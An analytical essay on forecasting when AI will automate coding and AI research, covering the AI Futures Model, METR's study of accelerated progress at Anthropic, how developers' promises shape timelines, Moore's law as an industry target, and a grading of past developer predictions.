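Before anyone had measured time horizons, forecasters often based their dates on computing power. The best-known example is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it might take to train a human-level AI, and then estimated how soon someone could afford that much. Her forecast was originally about 2050, and a later update moved it to about 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

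Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. These estimates concern what AI is capable of doing, whether or not companies have put it to work.

The weak point of both models is their estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs, because nobody has ever observed this amount. A requirement a hundred times higher would produce a later date, and forecasters would find little in the behaviour of present systems to show that the lower estimate was wrong. Newer models still include the growth of computing power and the feedback loop, but they estimate the requirement from measurements of existing AI.

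### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model is the most developed of these. It measures progress in effective compute and simulates three connected processes.

The model starts with coding, where AI can do a larger share of the company's tasks as effective compute rises. It combines the work of AI agents and human engineers into a total amount of coding labour, and calculates the uplift from that. The modellers have to decide whether AI masters the tasks at about the same time or takes much longer to master a long tail of difficult ones. They assume that AI will eventually do all of them, because they find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever.

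Research judgement, or taste, improves alongside coding but at its own rate. AI with better taste wastes less computing power on poor experiments. One setting is how fast AI's taste improves as the models improve. Another is how much more a researcher with the best taste gets done than one with median taste, which Lifland puts at about a factor of four.

In the feedback loop, more coding labour and better taste produce more efficient methods, which raise effective compute and so make the next AI better at both coding and taste. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the training run to the simulation, because a better method has no effect until the company has trained a model with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

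The loop might be too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger for each generation of AI to bring about the next without a slowdown. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. His argument mainly concerns what happens after coding is automated, because AI could become an Automated Coder on the existing trend even if the loop contributed very little.

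### Dating the Automated Coder by horizon, uplift and revenue

The simulation cannot date the Automated Coder without an estimate of how much effective compute the stage requires. The group first estimated this from METR's time horizons. By August 2026 it saw large weaknesses in that method, because the required horizon is very uncertain and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

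The group now prefers coding uplift. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1, which is the gain from AI, grows exponentially. If *U* is the uplift now and *A* is the uplift of an Automated Coder, the wait is

*t* = *d* × log₂((*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1)).

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at the Automated Coder stage. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. In the full model the required uplift is 32, which would delay the date only to September 2028.

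The other two estimates, present uplift and its doubling time, matter more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study of developers, as something like a lower bound on present uplift. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. His five-month doubling time is a compromise. Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift going from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would put the date at November 2027.

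The surveys are weak evidence for a growth rate. The 1.25 was the median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two figures come from different people and use different kinds of average. The AI Futures Project replies that employees who overestimate by a constant proportion would still give the right doubling time. That is correct if the constant proportion applies to the gain from AI, but enthusiasm for a new model could easily increase that proportion.

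The remaining method uses revenue. The group fits the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess a company's revenue when it has just reached the stage, then find the date when the trend reaches that amount. Revenue is easier to verify than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses for customers instead of research. The amount an Automated Coder would earn is also at least as hard to guess as the horizon it would need.

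The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is stronger evidence because he guessed the inputs without first calculating what they implied, but he made all the guesses himself, with the same general view of AI. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before settling his inputs for it, so agreement among his dates is weaker evidence.

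### How the forecasts moved

The group's dates first moved later and then much earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the story in 2027, which Kokotajlo still considered the most likely year. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, the team's model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, and Lifland's median was 2030.

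By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported his new estimate as "around 2030", and the new AI Futures Model put superintelligence in 2034. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took this as a retreat, and wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that governments and investors had built their plans on a fantasy. He was right to criticize readers who had treated 2027 as settled, but moving the median by a year or two does not refute a forecast whose range already covered the new date.

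The first-quarter update of 2026 reversed the previous shift toward later dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project said METR's new task set showed a faster trend and new models had kept up with it, so Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On the simple formula, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

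In August the dates became only slightly earlier, though the group had added the uplift and revenue methods and corrected a flaw in its code. The old version assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research, which would have made the projected dates too early once AI began to help. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

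The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in the update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecasters focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. AI research involves much coding, so an Automated Coder would presumably arrive no later than SAR.

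### The evidence behind the November forecast

The biggest reason for the change was a study that METR published on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

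Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, roughly 2 to the power 0.8. The figure applies to overall progress, so staff would have to work much more than 1.7 times as fast to achieve it, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The group then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

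| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress continues without speeding up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of their uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point adds more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
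| Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

Most of these dates are less independent than they look, because METR's study, the staff estimates and the figures on automation all describe one company. For the filtered model, the group runs many simulations with different settings and keeps those that match METR's estimate. But the original settings made a match very unlikely, so the remaining simulations come from the extremes of a model that had just made a large error. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

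The study has gaps that outsiders cannot fill. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that he told readers the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

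Most of the evidence that remains public comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also dismissed informal polls, in which staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, as very weak evidence.

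Other critics accept the acceleration but doubt that AI caused most of it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in his own name, describes sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But money also buys staff and computing power for experiments, so METR could be right about training compute and still credit AI with too much of the acceleration. Naam also says that some of Anthropic's gain in public results came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than leading.

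The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks most of the news was old, since the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. Not everyone had believed them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

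Some values in METR's own range would mean Greenblatt was right. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the same calculation gives an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.2. That is within the range he expected, and the main reason for bringing SAR forward to 2027 would disappear. At the top of METR's range, the acceleration is 2.4, and even the November dates might be too late.

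## What developers' promises do to the path being forecast

If spending explains part of the recent acceleration, a forecaster also needs to know why investors keep supplying the money. One reason is that they believe what developers tell them about the future, so a developer's prediction about AI can change how soon that AI arrives.

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a future technology change what people do in the present. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises Borup, Brown and colleagues' *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) as examining how promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which then make the promises easier to keep. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful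 and someone has to keep funding it.

### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. At first, a developer only says a technology could do something. Once investors have funded the technology and partners have made plans that depend on it, the developer has to deliver, and its suppliers and rivals have to keep up. Van Lente traced this process at several levels, including the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

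Drawing on work by van Lente and Rip, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) says in *Artificial intelligence* that people will dismiss a promise as a pipe dream unless they can connect it to what researchers can already do. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises make a new technology look necessary and help many organisations coordinate their plans.

OpenAI's pursuit of AGI is an example of the cycle. In 2018 the company declared that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, credits this statement with making the term respectable among companies, investors and journalists. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers published results suggesting that larger models perform better. The later success of ChatGPT seemed to confirm those results, and investors could now connect the promise of AGI to a product they had seen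 working.

Large investments followed developers' promises. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, partly to provide funding and infrastructure for AGI. In April 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, then the largest ever for a private technology startup.

The money brought more definite obligations. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI financially, as the point when OpenAI has generated at least $100 billion in profits. Large technology companies also backed Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project, so builders and suppliers had to plan for demand that did not yet exist. Altman then set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which gave OpenAI's staff a deadline and its rivals a date to beat.

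This sequence does not prove that the promise caused the funding. By January 2023 investors could also see a very popular product, and some might have invested for that alone. But the promise probably affected the amount, because $40 billion is hard to justify by a chatbot's sales unless investors expect something much more valuable to follow.

The cycle can break, as it did after earlier AI booms, when disappointed businesses and governments withdrew. But a failed promise doesn't always discredit the people who made it. They can blame a lack of money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready, as Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation*. Each excuse is also an argument for giving the next attempt more money or fewer rules.

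Promises may change the order of the stages as well as their dates. A company that has promised an automated researcher has a reason to spend more on teaching its models to program and less on, say, robotics. AI would then become an Automated Coder earlier, while its other abilities fell further behind. Coding is also easier to train than other abilities, so it's hard to tell how much of its lead over them comes from the promise.

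### Moore's law as an industry target

Moore's law, whose history Mollick (2006) traces, is the best-documented case of a forecast that helped to bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wanted to find the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Putting more components on a chip spread the cost of the silicon but also produced more defective chips, so the cost per component fell and then rose again. Moore plotted the lowest-cost number of components over several years and found that it was doubling annually. From a graph with five points, he predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which proved quite accurate.

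In 1975 Gordon Moore lengthened the doubling time in his forecast to two years. He later said he doubted that anyone was planning a business around the forecast then. That changed as Moore's law became famous. Chip companies must begin research years before they sell a product, and the law gave them a pace to plan for. In the early 1990s the American industry drew up a joint roadmap to keep research on all the related technologies in step with that pace.

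People in the industry describe the effect in similar terms. Bits&Chips, a technology magazine, quotes Moore as agreeing that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once people accept it. *The ongoing evolution of Moore’s Law*, published by the chipmaking equipment company ASML, calls the law a target that the industry imposed on itself, mainly for economic reasons. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* argues that none of the progress was inevitable and credits the engineers who worked to meet the expectation.

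This testimony is good evidence that companies used Moore's law as a target, but much weaker evidence of how far the target sped them up, since nobody can observe the same industry without it. Chips would probably have improved quickly even without the target. Mollick thinks foreign competition was critical to keeping up the pace. Demand for memory chips was also almost unlimited, and the standard method of printing circuits kept improving long after companies had expected to replace it.

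The law's record also looks better than it was. Moore's 1975 graph had no points between 1965 and 1968, because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible and could find hardly any from those years. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in two magazines without explaining the gap, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth. Moore had also left the new doubling time vague, and people applied his name to a cycle of about 26 months only after the industry had settled into it. A forecaster should therefore be wary of using Moore's law to argue that a target makes progress reliable.

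METR's time horizons could become a similar target. If AI companies planned their models to stay on the trend, the trend might continue partly because they were aiming at it. They might also train on tasks that resemble METR's, in which case the measured horizon would rise faster than the models' ability to do real work.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also make itself wrong. If officials believe that AI will soon automate AI research, they may restrict training or require tests that take months, and that automation then comes later than predicted. The forecast may still have been right about what would have happened without those measures.

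Not every alarming forecast has this effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 because of the risks to society. The letter attracted worldwide coverage, but OpenAI later built GPT-5. A warning may even speed up development. Belsunces Gonçalves describes how military analysts compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an arms race between the United States and China. A government that believes them might respond with caution, or it might spend more to win.

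Some simple arithmetic shows the forecaster's difficulty. Suppose the Automated Coder would have a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that for every 10 percentage points in the published forecast, governments and companies take precautions that lower the real chance by 4 points. If *p* is the published probability and *q* is the real one, then

*q* = 0.6 − 0.4*p*.

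Publishing a forecast of 60% lowers the real chance to 36%, which makes the forecast wrong. Only a forecast of about 43% stays right once published.

When a forecast affects funding, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose investors will pay for a project only if they think it has at least a 30% chance of success, and that its chance is 60% with their money and 10% without it. If a forecaster they trust says 60%, they invest and the forecast is correct. A forecast of 10% would also be correct, because the investors would stay away. More evidence about the technology wouldn't help the forecaster choose between the two numbers, since the project's chance of success depends on which one investors believe.

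### Two studies of what developers say

Barkett compared two essays that the heads of rival companies published within weeks of each other in 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is about 10,000. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording and omissions support its writer's position. Barkett first read each essay separately, then compared them and found four features they shared despite their different styles.

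| Barkett's term | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Rejects the role of prophet, then makes sweeping prophecies | Amodei criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then foresees a doubled human lifespan |
| Teleological naturalization | Presents AGI as the next step in history | Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages |
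| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a risk, then returns to the hopeful forecast | Altman mentions lost jobs, then says he has no fear that people will run out of things to do |
| Implicit indispensability | Makes the companies seem essential without discussing their business | Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors |

For a forecaster, the worst of these habits is presenting AGI as the next step in history, because it hides the decisions about funding and regulation that the date of its arrival depends on. A trajectory forecast needs to state those conditions.

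Barkett infers that being unregulated and having a great deal of money at stake pushes the companies' leaders towards this language, whatever their personalities. Two essays are little evidence for this. Amodei's appeared after Altman's, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures could explain some of the similarity. The study doesn't measure whether readers believed what they read, so it can't show that the essays brought in money or delayed regulation.

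Some of Barkett's readings are open to dispute. Barkett counts an admission of uncertainty as genuine only if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. He then guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Barkett accepts the list as a real attempt at analysis but thinks its purpose is to make the optimism look carefully reasoned. A more sympathetic reader could say the limits are why Amodei's main guess is a tenfold speed-up, even if he is open to a hundredfold one.

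Belsunces Gonçalves studies a larger and looser set of statements and documents from prominent people in AI, and gives no rule for choosing them. The paper introduces the idea of deep hype. Ordinary hype is a short burst of excitement about a product, which ends when people find out what the product can do. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation. These promises are so distant and vague that almost nobody can check them, so attention and investment can continue for much longer.

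The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the vagueness helps the promoters in each case. Uncertainty about timing, for example, lets them urge investors to hurry and also deflect complaints that AGI hasn't arrived.

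Altman's remark in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away fits this description well. Two thousand days from then would end in March 2030, and five thousand in June 2038. Other claims fit it badly. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Altman's deadline for an automated researcher is the same year. People will be able to check both quite soon, although they may argue about the definitions.

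Belsunces Gonçalves also says that developers' dates often shift with funding cycles and competitive pressure. This is plausible and would matter a great deal to forecasters, but the paper doesn't compare the timing of the predictions with that of the funding rounds, which would be the obvious test.

### Whether the developers are right anyway

Developers may simply be reporting what they see. The last point on Moore's 1965 graph came from a chip that his employer had not yet released, and he later said that his position put him a year or two ahead of most people. An AI company that predicts an early date may likewise be relying on unreleased models.

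Inside knowledge can also mislead. In 1975 Moore expected a new type of memory chip to go on sale within a few years. It would use almost all the available space, leaving little room for better design to help, so he predicted that growth would slow by 1980. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost immediately. Moore predicted the new rate correctly but expected the slowdown too late, because he trusted a product that everyone in the industry expected to work.

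Some developers also warn about their own technology and ask for slower progress, which could reduce their sales. Altman told the US Senate about the dangers of AGI in May 2023. Belsunces Gonçalves treats such warnings as part of the hype, because they make the technology sound powerful and cast company leaders as its guardians. That could be true of some warnings, but if promises of abundance and warnings of disaster both count as hype, it is hard to imagine what an honest developer could say that wouldn't count as hype too.

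It is more useful to ask what the speaker stands to lose. An executive loses very little by talking in general terms about grave risks. A company stands to lose more by asking for a binding limit on training, though perhaps not if it is ahead and wants its rivals held back. A company that pauses some of its own training, as OpenAI did in 2026, gives up time that its rivals could use.

A claim can be useful to the person making it and still be true. Moore's law helped the chip industry organise itself, and chips did improve very quickly. Barkett says explicitly that the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves is less careful, and at one point calls AGI a fiction because it is "not technically feasible". The social role of the promises cannot establish that AGI is infeasible. Researchers disagree about this, and the paper cites some who think present methods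 can never produce AGI and others who think language models already have. A developer's motives are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show whether the predicted date is right.

### Forecasting an outcome the forecast can change

Most forecasters can ignore their own influence because few investors or officials will read them. Developers and widely read groups like the AI Futures Project can't, because their forecasts could noticeably shift the dates they predict. In the earlier calculation, a doubling time of four months puts the Automated Coder in June 2029. If a forecast drew in enough extra money to shorten the doubling time to three and a half months, the date would move to early 2029.

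Forecasters whose predictions could affect AI development should say which reactions to those predictions they have taken into account. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, which excludes most of the ways the forecast could prevent itself from coming true. The condition doesn't cover money that people might invest because they believe the forecast, so the published dates still depend on investors remaining convinced. Separate estimates for scenarios in which funding keeps growing, funding stalls or governments intervene would let readers judge for themselves how likely each reaction is.

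Forecasters also have to avoid counting a promise twice. If investors believed OpenAI and paid for more computing power, the trend for training compute already includes that effect. Moving the date earlier because OpenAI has announced a goal for 2028 would count it again, unless the announcement contains new information, such as results from an unreleased model. Agreement between experts needs similar care, since the same promises may have influenced them all. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes technology as saturated with formal and informal predictions.

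The doubling time in Moore's law, the chips it covered and the quantity it measured all changed over the years, but most people went on treating it as a single successful prediction. A forecaster who expects companies to aim at a published trend should therefore record the forecast's original wording, its data and how the data were selected, so that nobody can later adjust the forecast to fit what the companies achieved.

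## Deciding how much a developer's promise should count

Original wording matters just as much when the forecast is a developer's promise. To weigh a promise, a forecaster can first record its exact words and date, then add a resolution criterion if the speaker gave none. The next steps are to consider what the speaker can see that outsiders can't, and what the speaker gains by making the claim. Finally, the forecaster can estimate how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

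### Fixing the words and the test

In March 2025 Anthropic gave three versions of one forecast within a week. In its submission to the US government, dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, it summarised the submission more strongly, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". On 10 March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields were two, three or maybe four years away, and put his confidence at 70% or 80% (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

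"Could emerge as soon as" fits almost any outcome, including no powerful AI for decades. "We expect" implies a probability above 50%. Amodei's spoken version gives an explicit probability, but its deadline is as late as March 2029. Critics will be tempted to grade the boldest version and defenders the mildest, so a forecaster should choose one and keep to it. The website version is the best choice here because Anthropic published it and it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

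Journalists sometimes make a claim sound even more certain. At the same event, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that within a year "we may be in a world" where it wrote practically all of it. Fortune (2025) quoted the sentence correctly, but its photo caption left out the "may" and reported him as saying that AI would write all code within a year.

Anthropic listed four properties of powerful AI but gave no test for them, and Redwood Research supplied one. It inferred that such a system could do practically all AI research, practically all the remote scientific work at most companies in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can do none of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong. This test is generous to Anthropic, which makes a failure hard to dispute. The drawback is that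 if AI could do only one of the three, the forecast would not be clearly wrong, even though the AI might still lack some of the listed properties, such as the ability to control laboratory equipment and robots.

### What the speaker sees and gains

AI companies are better placed than anyone else to track how far AI has automated AI research, and Sarma and colleagues consider outsiders' guesses based on indirect signs far less reliable. A chief executive's claim about code at his own company therefore deserves more weight than his claim about programmers worldwide, whose work he knows little better than a journalist does.

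Even people with inside knowledge can misstate the facts in conversation. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded, partly from private conversations with employees, that the true share was about half. It treats precise statements in Anthropic's formal documents as more reliable, because more people check them before publication.

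The most formal document so far is the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares, which puts the figure for September 2026 at over 90%. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that this number comes from internal records that no third party has verified. The number also helps promote Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic sells. But US law makes a company liable for materially false statements in a prospectus, so inventing the figure would be very risky. If the figure is misleading, the most likely reason is that Anthropic chose what to count in a way that flatters its product.

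Developers can gain more than money from a promise. Barkett describes a sceptical view that talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high, while talk of helping humanity reduces the risk of regulation. A forecaster only has to judge whether the speaker would have made the claim anyway, not which motive was at work.

### How far a claim should move a probability

Bayes' theorem turns that judgement into a number. Let *p* be the probability that a stage arrives by some date, before anyone has heard the developer's claim. Let *a* be the chance that the developer makes the claim if it is true, and *b* the chance that it makes the claim if it is false. After the claim, the probability is

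*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stage has a 20% chance of arriving on time (*p*), and that the developer would promise it in 90% of the cases where it does (*a*) and 60% of the cases where it doesn't (*b*). In 100 such cases, the stage would arrive on time in 20, and the developer would have promised it in 18 of them. The developer would also have promised it in 48 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 66 promises would come true, so a promise raises the probability from 20% to only 27%. If *b* were 20% instead, 18 of 34 promises would come true, and a promise would raise the probability to 53%.

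A forecaster can learn more from a developer's silence than from its promise. With the original numbers, the developer makes no promise in 2 of the 20 true cases and in 32 of the 80 false ones. So if a company that usually makes such promises has not made this one, the probability drops from 20% to about 6%.

Repeating a claim adds much less evidence than it seems to, because executives at one company may all be repeating the same internal target. If they are, the probability should stay close to 27% even when three of them make the claim. A forecaster who treats them as independent would raise it to 46%.

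The hard part is estimating *b*. A list of a developer's past promises shows how often they came true, which is a different quantity. To find *b*, a forecaster would also need the cases in which a stage failed to arrive and the developer had never promised it, and people rarely record them. The forecaster can still use the list to check the result. If claims of some kind leave the probability at about 27%, then roughly a quarter of them should come true.

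### How past promises turned out

In the grades below, a claim is kept if the event happened by the stated date, late if it happened afterwards, failed if the date has passed and it still hasn't happened, and untestable if nobody can say what would count as keeping it. Late and failed claims need separate grades because a forecaster can correct for a developer who is usually a year late, but not for one who promises things that never happen. Some claims turn out too modest, which is also a forecasting error.

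| Claim | Speaker and year | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei, 2025 | September 2025 | Failed for programming in general, late at Anthropic |
| AI is "smarter than any single human" | Elon Musk, 2024 | End of 2025 | Failed |
| AI works alone for a full eight-hour day | Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | Mid-2026 | Kept at a 50% success rate, failed at 80% |
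| An automated research intern | OpenAI, 2025 | September 2026 | Kept, on OpenAI's own definition and measurements |
| AI can make "very small discoveries" | OpenAI, 2025 | 2026 | Untestable |
| Revenue of up to $34.5 billion in 2027 | Anthropic, 2025 | End of 2027 | Probably too modest |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic, 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects such statements and grades those already due, calls this mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. METR first estimated that the best model at the end of 2025 failed half of all five-hour software tasks, which plenty of engineers can do. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and would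 come in 2026 "for sure". Only a few weeks of 2026 remain, and that prediction will almost certainly fail. When a speaker makes much the same prediction every year for the following year, *b* is close to 100%, and the prediction should barely change anyone's estimate.

Schrittwieser's forecast shows how much a missing success rate can matter. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the best 80% horizon in May was only about three hours.

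OpenAI's prediction that AI would make "very small discoveries" can't be tested because the company didn't say how large a discovery had to be to count. Its prediction that AI would make "more significant" ones in 2028 and beyond has the same problem, and it also has no end date.

According to press reports from early 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of up to $34.5 billion for 2027. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The prospectus also gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic divided by its September headcount of 5,300, its revenue for those months was about $35 billion, already above the top of its projection for 2027. A company can evidently be too optimistic about how soon AI will do something and still underestimate how much people will pay for it.

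The forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is behind schedule. Redwood Research worked out that for it to come true, by September 2026 AI would have to be making research engineers about five times as fast and completing most tasks that take an engineer many months. By December it would have to have automated research engineering almost entirely. But OpenAI reported in September that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November 2025, Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is a reason to go somewhat higher, but only a few months are left.

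In 2026 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is so wide for a forecast of three to six months that almost nothing could count as a miss.

The list above can't show how often developers' promises fail in general. Taylor found that most of the forecasts due in 2025 had overestimated AI, but noted that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive progress. Collections of predictions also rarely include dull claims that came true.

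### The share of code written by AI

Of the developers' promises, the 90% forecast comes closest to the Automated Coder. Amodei was talking about programming in general, and on that reading he was wrong. Microsoft put AI's share of its code at about 30% in April 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). In the same month, Google's chief executive said that well over 30% of the code its engineers submitted involved AI suggestions they had accepted. By early 2026, Google put the share that AI wrote at about half. Both companies sell AI and encourage their staff to use it, so the share elsewhere was probably lower. When the forecast came due, The Information had Anthropic's own chatbot grade it, and the chatbot gave it an F, though its industry-wide estimates are too rough to be conclusive.

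Read more charitably, the forecast applies only to Anthropic. The figures below come from Redwood Research, Nolan, the prospectus and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Code merged into the company's codebase |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, as Redwood Research estimated them |
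| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Code across the company |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase |

If the last two figures are comparable, AI's share passed 90% between May and September 2026, eight to twelve months later than forecast. They may not be comparable, because the prospectus does not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also does not make clear how much of the code is used without human corrections.

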